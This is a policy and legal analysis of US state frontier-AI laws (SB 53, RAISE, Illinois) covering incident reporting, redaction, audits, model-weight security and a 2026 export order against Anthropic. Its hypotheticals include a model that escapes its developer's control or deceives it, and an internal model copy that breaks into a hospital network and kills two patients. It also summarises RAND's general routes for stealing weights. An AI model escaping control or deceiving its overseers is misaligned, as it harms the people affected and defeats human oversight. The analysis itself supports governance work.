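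At least in California, the clause answers the objection to states holding sensitive reports more fully than any redaction could, because the state need never hold the report. But it works only if the federal government first writes a reporting standard. Those who want federal agencies to receive this information can arrange that without displacing the rest of SB 53.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's exception for duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract. A secrecy term in a Pentagon contract could excuse a company from reporting a failure in a classified project to Cal OES. The exception covers more than purchases, so a confidentiality term in a federal testing agreement might also qualify, if the agreement is a contract. A federal agency and a company could then agree to exempt the company from a California duty without action by Congress or a court.

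New York's act has no such exception, and neither do the sections of the Illinois act that contain its duties and penalties. A contractor in either state would have to persuade a court that federal law displaced the state's reporting duty, which is harder than citing an exception in the statute. But all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess the dangers of, for example, a lawful military use of its model.

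### A biological-weapons case

Suppose that in 2028 a developer finds in its logs that its model guided a user through steps in growing and spreading a pathogen, including details that no public source explains. The company closes the account and calls the FBI, which arrests the user before he has made anything.

No state is likely to be entitled to a report. The event is probably not a critical safety incident under any of the three laws, because nobody stole the weights, the model did not escape control or deceive its developer, and no harm followed. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to critical safety incidents. Security agencies would want to hear about a near miss like this one, but the incident clauses do not require the developer to tell anyone. If the developer's framework promised to notify the government, breaking that promise would be a violation. In California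 and Illinois, safety staff could also report a specific and substantial danger to a federal authority or the state Attorney General, and the law would protect them from retaliation. New York's act has no whistleblower clause.

Now suppose the FBI arrives too late and sixty people fall seriously ill. That exceeds the laws' threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is 50 people killed or seriously injured. If the man had injured only three people, the company might have argued that no catastrophic risk had materialised, and the statutes do not clearly settle whether that argument would succeed. The company might also argue that the user could have found much the same information elsewhere, since all three laws exclude that kind of help.

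With sixty victims, the timetable would run as follows, starting at nine on a Monday morning when the company connects its logs to the outbreak:

1. By nine on Tuesday, if more people are at imminent risk, the company must tell an appropriate authority. The laws mention law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction, and for a biological attack the FBI is an obvious choice.
2. By nine on Thursday, it must report to New York's DFS office and to both the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois Attorney General.
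3. Within 15 days of the discovery, it must report to Cal OES. The 24-hour notice may not replace this report, so a careful company would file both.

None of the three laws requires a developer to notify a state before it notifies the FBI or CAISI, and under California's ordinary deadline federal agents could have the facts two weeks before Cal OES does. New York is stricter with a company that has opted for a designated federal standard, which must send the state its copy at the same time as the federal report. None of the laws lets a company delay its state report because federal investigators have informally asked it to stay silent, though a court order or a valid federal secrecy rule could override the state deadline.

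The reports need not include the pathogen's recipe or the user's conversation with the model. "A user obtained expert-level help in producing a pathogen, and about sixty people are ill" would cover most of what the form requires. Even so, four state offices would know that a particular model can give such help. That information would be useful to an adversary, and each office is another place it could be stolen from. New York might later ask for more, since its office can write rules and may consider requiring information about an incident's aftermath. Requiring the full conversation would be much harder to defend on security grounds than the current form.

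The public would not see the incident reports themselves. The states will publish only anonymous, combined figures, and must leave out anything that would compromise national security. Cal OES will publish these figures from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 at the latest. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still be able to guess which company a serious incident involved. That company does not have to comment, but it must not publish a materially false or misleading statement about the risk.

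### Who checks a redaction

In California, the company decides what to redact for national security. Nobody checks the redactions before the document is published, and no federal agency has to agree to them. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full safety protocol on request, but SB 53 does not include that right. New York also scaled back the state's access. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original RAISE Act required developers to give their protocols to the authorities. The final act lets the new DFS office consider whether to request frameworks through regulation.

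A sceptic can fairly object that this lets a company judge for itself what to keep secret. The problem is worst for the most sensitive subjects, because a company may also withhold its explanation for an omission if explaining would reveal the secret. A reader who finds a blank under "biological risk thresholds" cannot tell whether the company is keeping information from terrorists or avoiding embarrassment.

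The drafters left ways to challenge a bad redaction. A removal must be "necessary", and California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. Developers must keep the redacted text for five years, so it should still exist if the state sues. But an Attorney General who has not seen the text has little to base a suit on. The most likely source of information is an employee, whom SB 53 protects for reporting a violation of the act to the Attorney General. The maximum penalty is modest for companies of this size. California's legislature cut it from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, and New York cut its original penalties by the same proportion.

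Letting companies certify their own redactions weakens the duty to publish but does not eliminate it. A company can hide a test result, but it cannot use redaction to avoid having a framework, following it or reporting incidents. A framework with every threshold redacted would hardly describe how the developer sets them. The clause is least reliable for showing whether a given model came close to a dangerous capability, which is what outsiders most want to know.

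A company can also redact too little, because the laws allow but do not require it to remove security-sensitive details, and no official reviews the document before publication. Federal rules may still forbid publication, and the company has its own reasons for caution. The state laws add little to this risk, since a company can comply by publishing a summary. The California Legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so much of this material was online before any state required it.

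### What an outside auditor would see

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires someone outside the company to read the unredacted versions of its published documents. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no notes and remove nothing.

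The audit covers compliance with the section containing the redaction clause, so the auditor should have to check whether each redaction was necessary. That partly answers the sceptic, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The act also does not require the auditor to know what a foreign intelligence service would find useful, so an auditor who doubts a national-security redaction may be no better able than the company to judge it.

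State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access, they still receive the redacted version. This limits what a breach of a state computer could expose, but it also leaves the state dependent on a private firm's judgment. To see the rest, the state would need to take further steps, perhaps a lawsuit. The act provides for that possibility by exempting any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests.

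OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Two years earlier, OpenAI had argued that the federal government should set frontier safety rules. OpenAI may still have preferred a federal law, but its support for the bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that state reporting and audits in themselves endanger national security.

California considered a similar duty in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires no outside audits, only that companies describe how they use third parties and how far those parties took part in assessing a model.

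Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 fill part of the gap. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

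Under SB 813, developers can choose whether to hire an auditor, and a designated auditor can see only what the developer agrees by contract to share. The auditor reports to the state each year on its own methods, funding and governance, and may redact the report for national security, as developers can. It does not have to report what it found in any developer's model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

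## State rules on protecting model weights from theft

The redaction clauses protect what a developer writes about its model, but a foreign government would gain far more from the model itself. If its intelligence service copied the weights of an American frontier model, the country would have the model's abilities without doing the years of research behind them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that each include a clause about weight theft. Those clauses are the best evidence that state law can serve national security, although they require much less of developers than earlier bills did.

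### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, including government security specialists and AI company staff. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a thief could generate 750,000 words with a stolen model for under $5. The thief would also need suitable computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought the weights might reveal the architecture.

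Developers already have a commercial reason to protect model weights, which are expensive to produce. But a developer does not suffer all the harm from a theft. If the thieves use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. States regulate many other businesses for the same reason, and the argument applies whether the thief is a criminal or a spy.

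There is no point in guarding an open model's weights against theft, because the developer has already published them. None of the three state laws forbids publication.

### How weights get out

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Outsiders can exploit a software flaw, steal a password or find a poorly protected copy. Employees can take the weights for money or under threat, and a rival can get its own person hired. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Attackers can also go through suppliers, since a developer depends on other companies' software and equipment and gives some vendors access to its information. Strong protection against one of these routes does little to block the others.

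Because a frontier model takes up terabytes, a company can make theft slow and easy to notice by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that store the model. If the only connection out carried one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days.

In 2024 RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and a leak that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Neither is evidence of theft by a foreign intelligence service, but public cases are a poor guide to what such services do. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of from well-resourced states had never become public.

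### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each:

- SL1 should stop amateurs. The measures include multifactor login and fairly regular software updates.
- SL2 should stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target. The company keeps its weights on servers and off employees' own devices, and outside reviewers test its defences.
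- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive steps may need more than one person's approval.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored hacking groups. The company isolates the machines that store the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them.
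- SL5 should stop an operation to which one of the world's most capable cyber powers gives top priority.

A company could therefore reach SL3, with an insider-threat programme and constant testing by people hired to break in, and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Even SL5, the top level, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to set detailed requirements for it, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" the most serious attacks. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests it is still far off.

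Developers' own safety frameworks often take a similar approach. They match the protection to the danger of the model and name the attackers it should keep out. When RAND looked at these frameworks in 2024, they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Outsiders also have difficulty checking a company's claim that it has reached a given security level. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging which real systems meet them is "challenging and even controversial".

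### Having protections and describing them

California's SB 1047 contained the strongest duty. It would have required a developer to put in place "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections, suited to the model's risks, before training began. The bill named "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded intruders who establish themselves inside an organisation's systems. That description fits the attackers at RAND's two highest levels. A company that took reasonable precautions would have complied even if its weights were stolen.

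The first version of RAISE, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), instead required developers to write a protocol describing "reasonable" protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", and to implement it before deploying a model. Even if a developer described its protections accurately, a state lawyer could still have argued that they were inadequate.

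The enacted laws dropped the word "reasonable" from this duty. *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer to describe its approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, and to follow that description. The final RAISE Act, as amended by a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), has the same clause but requires the description to be "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording and added an annual audit.

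| | Duty on weight security | Attackers mentioned | When a developer must report a weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Have reasonable protections before training | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE, first version | Describe reasonable protections and implement them before deployment | Sophisticated actors | If it gives evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
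| SB 53 | Describe own practices and follow them | Internal or external parties | If it results in death or injury |
| RAISE, final version | Describe own practices in detail and follow them | Internal or external parties | If it results in death or injury |
| SB 315 | Describe own practices and follow them, with a yearly audit, from 2028 | Internal or external parties | If it results in death or injury |

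Suppose a company lets 200 employees copy its weights to their laptops. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to find that practice unreasonable and order tighter controls. If the practice had led to a theft, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. Under SB 53, the company can probably continue if it describes the practice honestly. If it publishes a limit of 20 employees and then lets 200 copy the weights, it breaks the law even if nobody steals anything, and the penalty can reach $1 million.

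A duty to describe still has some force. It makes a voluntary promise binding and lets customers, investors and federal agencies compare companies. A developer must also publish material changes to its framework, so it cannot weaken the framework quietly. If it claims to have reached SL3, the claim must not be materially false or misleading, though a reasonable good-faith mistake is a defence. But the duty holds a developer only to what it promised, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. New York makes vague promises harder by requiring detail. The California Legislature acknowledged the limits of disclosure in its findings on SB 53, writing that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

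### What the state clauses leave out

The most serious gap for national security is that all three laws require a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model for its own military research, the developer would not have to report it to the states, even if it knew who had done it. Both SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists, among the changes to SB 53, the narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

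That change spares companies from reporting minor breaches, but it makes the rule least useful soon after a theft, when a warning would matter most. At that point, investigators may still be able to find the intruder's other victims, and hospitals and power companies can prepare for an attack. A company may still call the FBI voluntarily.

The weight clause also applies only to large developers, so a start-up could train a frontier model with investors' money without having to tell any of the three states how it protects the weights. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold and could have covered that company. A foreign intelligence service would care about the quality of the model, and a small company with weak defences might be an attractive target.

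There is also some doubt about which weights the clause covers, because SB 53 does not define "unreleased". If a developer offers a chatbot to the public but keeps the weights to itself, those weights are unreleased in the ordinary sense. But the company could argue that the clause covers only models it has not yet launched. New York and Illinois use the same word without defining it.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without taking the weights. In distillation, it collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. RAND counted distillation as an attack, though its experts agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was very uncertain. One defence in the SL3 benchmark is to limit how much the model can be used from one login. The state clauses refer to modifying or transferring weights, and distillation does neither, so a framework could probably omit distillation.

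The first version of New York's act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a low-budget imitator would have been exempt. The final act contains no provision on distillation.

Rules about weights also leave out research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques that make models better. An engineer can pass on some of these in a brief conversation, which no limit on data leaving a server will stop. A state clause about weights would not help a company whose rival had learned how to train an equally good model.

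### Federal standards and state law

Congress has passed no law equivalent to the state frontier laws. Federal agencies have written detailed security standards, but the two that RAND included in its SL3 benchmark were not designed for AI developers. One, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), protects sensitive government information on outside organisations' computers. The other is the top level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. A developer must meet such standards when it signs a government contract that requires them, but the requirements do not necessarily cover the weights of a model it sells to the public.

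Export controls do not specify how a company must protect its model weights from theft, so a developer could comply with every licence condition and still store its weights carelessly.

It would be hard to argue that the state clauses conflict with either kind of federal rule. A developer could satisfy both governments by describing the Defense Department's controls in its California framework and following them. If its contract required part of the security plan to stay secret, the developer could redact that part from what it published.

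State law can also draw on federal expertise. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards. If CAISI and the NSA wrote a good standard for weight security, companies would have to address it in their frameworks, and California would not need to draft its own technical rules. But SB 53 does not give California the power to make companies adopt the standard.

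### Can a state judge defences against foreign intelligence services?

RAND's interviews support part of the objection that states lack the necessary expertise. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs, criminals and insiders could do, but they disagreed much more about the most capable nation-states, especially about their ability to eavesdrop on signals that equipment gives off and their access to large stocks of unknown software flaws. A lawsuit under SB 1047 could have required a California judge to decide whether a company's precautions against such attacks were reasonable.

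Under the enacted laws, states can mostly avoid that question by checking whether the company followed its own framework. If a framework says that two people must approve every direct use of the weights, an investigator can compare the access records with the approvals, which takes some technical skill but no security clearance. A promise to "protect against nation-state attackers" would be much harder to enforce, because the state would first have to establish what such protection requires.

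New York's final RAISE Act makes large frontier developers pay to run the new office in DFS, so the state could hire the security engineers it needs without drawing on general taxes. The act also requires privately held developers to disclose anyone who owns 5 per cent or more. RAND listed leverage over an organisation among the ways to obtain weights, and these disclosures may show who has that leverage.

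Illinois relies on auditors, who must describe any material departure from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Those should include the controls on weights. The act requires auditors to have access to experts in frontier-model safety but does not mention experience defending networks against spies.

Even a well-funded state office would need federal help with the highest levels of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting research methods from highly capable nation-states could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting and travel restrictions, and that some measures might need government support. California can check whether a company vets its employees, but it cannot search the CIA's files to see whether one of them has met a foreign intelligence officer. That is a reason for federal agencies to help developers defend themselves.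 State checks on ordinary safeguards are still just as useful, because many attackers are weaker than the best intelligence services, and a company that neglects basic security makes theft easier for all of them.

### Does publishing security practices help attackers?

A careless description of security measures could help an attacker. For example, RAND's SL3 measures include honeypots, which are decoys that alert the company when an intruder touches them. They are of little use once the company has disclosed their location. RAND accepted that companies have security information they cannot responsibly share.

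But RAND itself published a long list of recommended defences, sorted by the attackers they should stop. If a company's framework says that it isolates its weights and limits how fast data can leave, a foreign intelligence service would learn little that it could not learn from RAND's list. The service would want to know which equipment the company uses, how that equipment is configured and who holds the keys. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish those details, and its redaction clause lets the developer remove that kind of information.

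Secrecy also carries a risk, because outsiders who don't know how a company protects its weights can't tell whether its security team has misjudged the danger. RAND argued that policymakers needed a shared understanding of how much security a company's measures actually provide, because one team's idiosyncratic view could have effects far beyond the company.

### Could a weak standard become a safe harbour?

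A safe harbour rule protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. If those conditions are easy to meet, the rule can leave security worse than having no rule. A developer that had published and followed a modest framework might tell a court that it had done everything the law required, and invest no further in security.

The New York act does not give the developer that defence. Its duties add to those under other laws, and it does not limit existing rights or remedies. Someone injured through the misuse of a stolen model could still sue for negligence if state law otherwise allowed it. The developer's compliance might influence a jury, but the act does not make it decisive. SB 1047 would have taken a similar approach. A court deciding whether a developer had used reasonable care would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors,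 but no single factor would have been decisive.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 as SB 3444, would create a safe harbour for AI developers. A developer would not be liable for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that met these conditions but lost its weights through ordinary carelessness might therefore owe nothing to victims of the resulting harms. A qualifying agreement with a federal agency would also satisfy the publication conditions, so federal involvement would not remove the problem. A federal statute with the same shield would weaken developers' incentive to guard weights in all fifty states.

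## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and state disclosure duties

Export controls can restrict who may receive or use a model, but they do not tell a developer how to guard its weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, so for 18 days Anthropic was under both a federal national-security order and a state safety law. If the two kinds of regulation cannot coexist, the conflict should have appeared during those 18 days.

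### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend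 access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce acted after it learned of a reported way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

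On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

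Lutnick's final letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to inform it of malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane observed that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Developers and state regulators therefore have to plan for a similar order that could come with almost no warning.

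### What export law controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. For example, a machine tool is a good, the program that runs it is software, and the drawings for building it are technology.

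Sending any of these abroad is an export. A deemed export takes place inside the United States but counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons, so an engineer from Shanghai with a green card can read the drawings without a licence. A German colleague on a work visa may need one if exporting the drawings to Germany requires a licence.

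A deemed export requires a "release", which has a fairly narrow meaning. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal its technology, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

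Under the published-information exclusion in section 734.7, the regulations do not apply to unclassified technology and software that the owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. This is broadly why open-weight models have escaped these controls. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its developer has published it.

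The exclusion covers the framework and transparency report that California requires, because developers post them on an open website. A confidential report to Cal OES falls outside the exclusion because it is not published, but giving a document to an American official in Sacramento is not an export. Export law is relevant to a confidential report only if the report contains controlled technology and a foreign person receives it.

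### The legal grounds for the order

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on a technology that is essential to national security and either emerging or foundational. Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

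Lutnick mentioned in the letter the risk that Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what military intelligence would use the models for.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, described two steps in Commerce's reasoning as novel. Commerce treated the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item, and it treated access to the model as an export. A Fable 5 user types a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

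The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

The order was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence. The Mayer Brown lawyers thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use, but they knew of no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

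*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's early assessment, called Commerce's legal framework "facially plausible". Rozenshtein thought weights were the easiest part of a model to control, since they are the actual technology. However, a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not its customers. To restrict customers, Commerce could argue that a model's answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack is itself technology, because it is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

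That argument fits poorly with Lutnick's letter, which named the models, not any particular kind of answer. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access. Commerce might also argue that access is equivalent to a release because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The regulations' treatment of object code counts against this, since they do not consider a program released merely because someone might laboriously reverse-engineer it.

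Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 before it identified the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

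Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to strike down.

If a developer claimed that such an order excused it from a state duty, the state could reply that Commerce had no power to issue the order. The national-security objection is strongest if the order is valid, so the example below assumes that it is.

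### Weights and remote access in December 2026

Before the Anthropic order, the federal government had tried to control model weights through a general rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more to the export-control list as entry 4E091. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), a developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and 15 other foreign destinations, and denial for everywhere else. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies produced with American-controlled equipment.

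California later used the same compute threshold in SB 53 but regulated different conduct. BIS controlled where the weights could go, while California required a developer to describe how it protected them. A company could have met both requirements by applying for a licence to export its weights and publishing its security practices.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration's BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule, and did not enforce it. BIS did not formally remove entry 4E091 until it released an interim rule on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The interim rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which BIS had scheduled for 19 November.

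The November rule regulates remote access to advanced chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. The rule can also apply to a data centre's customer that trains or provides models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule does not require a licence for every foreigner who sends a prompt to an American model on a server in the United States.

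As of December 2026, BIS enforces no list entry written for model weights. But a closed model's weights probably still count as technology under export law, so a developer could need a licence to send them to an embargoed country or a restricted user, and BIS could impose a wider requirement by letter.

Remote access to a model has no general licence requirement either. In June, Commerce claimed the power to impose one, and it has not renounced that claim. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority, but Congress had not enacted it by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had lobbied for the bill, which makes it harder for the agency to argue that it never needed the legislation.

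### A developer with duties to Commerce and California

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco releases a new model in March 2027. The next day, the Commerce Department sends the company a letter with the same terms as the one Anthropic received. A week later, a copy of the model that the company uses internally escapes its control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and two patients die.

California requires the company to publish a transparency report on the new model and a current frontier AI framework. The company must also send Cal OES a confidential report, because a loss of control that causes death is a critical safety incident. The question is whether any of these documents would have to contain something that export law restricts.

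| Material the developer holds | Type of material | Does California require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses and restrictions on use | Publishable description | Yes, in the transparency report |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Publishable description | Yes, in the transparency report |
| Danger thresholds, safeguards and weight-security practices | Publishable description, if the company leaves out exploitable detail | Yes, in the framework |
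| Date of the incident, why it qualifies and a short statement of what happened | Description, sent in confidence | Yes, in the incident report |
| Working attack code, full records of dangerous tests, unpublished training methods | Possibly controlled technical information | No |
| The learned numbers themselves | Weights | No |

New York and Illinois do not ask developers to hand over weights either. Of the three states' rules, the Illinois audit comes closest, but an auditor can check who used the weights by reading the access records, without a copy of the model.

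Technical information is harder to classify than model weights. "The model found serious flaws in widely used software" is a description, but a record of the test might include code that exploits one of those flaws. Under the government's theory, as Rozenshtein describes it, that code could count as technology even though a model wrote it. A company can leave the code out of a summary and still tell the public that it tested for the danger and found it.

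### Could the developer obey both governments?

An order with the same terms as Lutnick's would restrict access to the model but would not require a licence for every document about it. The developer could therefore publish its transparency report and framework without giving a foreign national access to anything the order covered. If the report had to state restrictions on use, the developer could write that foreign nationals may not use the model.

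Anthropic's conduct supports that reading. On the evening of 12 June, with the order in force, it published a statement that described Fable 5's safeguards, said that government bodies and private organisations had helped to test them, and gave its view of the remaining risk. Much of this is the kind of information a transparency report contains. Anthropic did not suggest that it needed a licence to publish it.

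If Commerce went further and required a licence to release technical information about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the developer might not know whether posting such details for the first time would break the order or whether the published-information exclusion would protect it. It could avoid the question by leaving the details out, which SB 53's redaction clause allows.

Unlike the drug maker in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, the developer would not have to leave the market to avoid the conflict, because the state law as written allows it to redact what federal law forbids it to publish.

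The redaction clause does not cover the incident report, so that report is a better test. A developer could write, "An internal copy of our model entered a hospital's network without permission, and two patients died." That sentence would provide much of what Cal OES's form requires, but a reader could not learn from it how to break into the network. The developer would not need a licence to give it to an American official within the 15-day deadline.

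Complying with both state and federal law would be impossible only if the state made a much more intrusive demand. California might order the developer to send the complete attack code to an office where only a foreign national could examine it. If Commerce required a licence for that release, the developer could not obey California without federal permission. Under *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the conflict would remain even though the company could apply for permission and might get it. A court would probably hold that federal law preempted the demand for the code, but the developer would still have to report that the incident happened.

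### Would disclosure defeat the purpose of the order?

Obstacle preemption depends on the order's purpose, and an order like Lutnick's is meant to keep a dangerous capability away from foreign military intelligence. A report explaining how to reproduce an attack would undermine that purpose, but a statement that the company tests for such attacks would not.

A published risk summary might confirm to an adversary that a model is worth stealing. But the order would reveal at least as much, since Commerce would be unlikely to restrict a harmless model. California's clause on weight security also supports the federal purpose.

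Timing could cause a more serious problem. If the hospital incident exposed a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, Commerce might order the developer to tell nobody outside the federal government for 30 days while engineers fixed it. California's reporting deadline would arrive halfway through that period. If the state report would reveal the flaw, the developer would have a respectable obstacle argument and perhaps an impossibility argument.

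Even then, much would depend on what Commerce had forbidden and whether it had the legal power to forbid it. An informal request from an official would be much weaker than a valid order. If the order covered only the technical details, the developer could still report the deaths and the loss of control. If it validly covered the whole incident, federal law would excuse the report for 30 days, but the framework and transparency report would remain due.

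Anthropic's June commitments would not add much to such an argument. A promise to inform the federal government of malicious activity does not prevent a company from informing California too. The exact terms are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot rule out a confidentiality clause. SB 53 excuses a developer only where the law's duties strictly conflict with a federal contract.

### Foreign nationals in a state office or an audit firm

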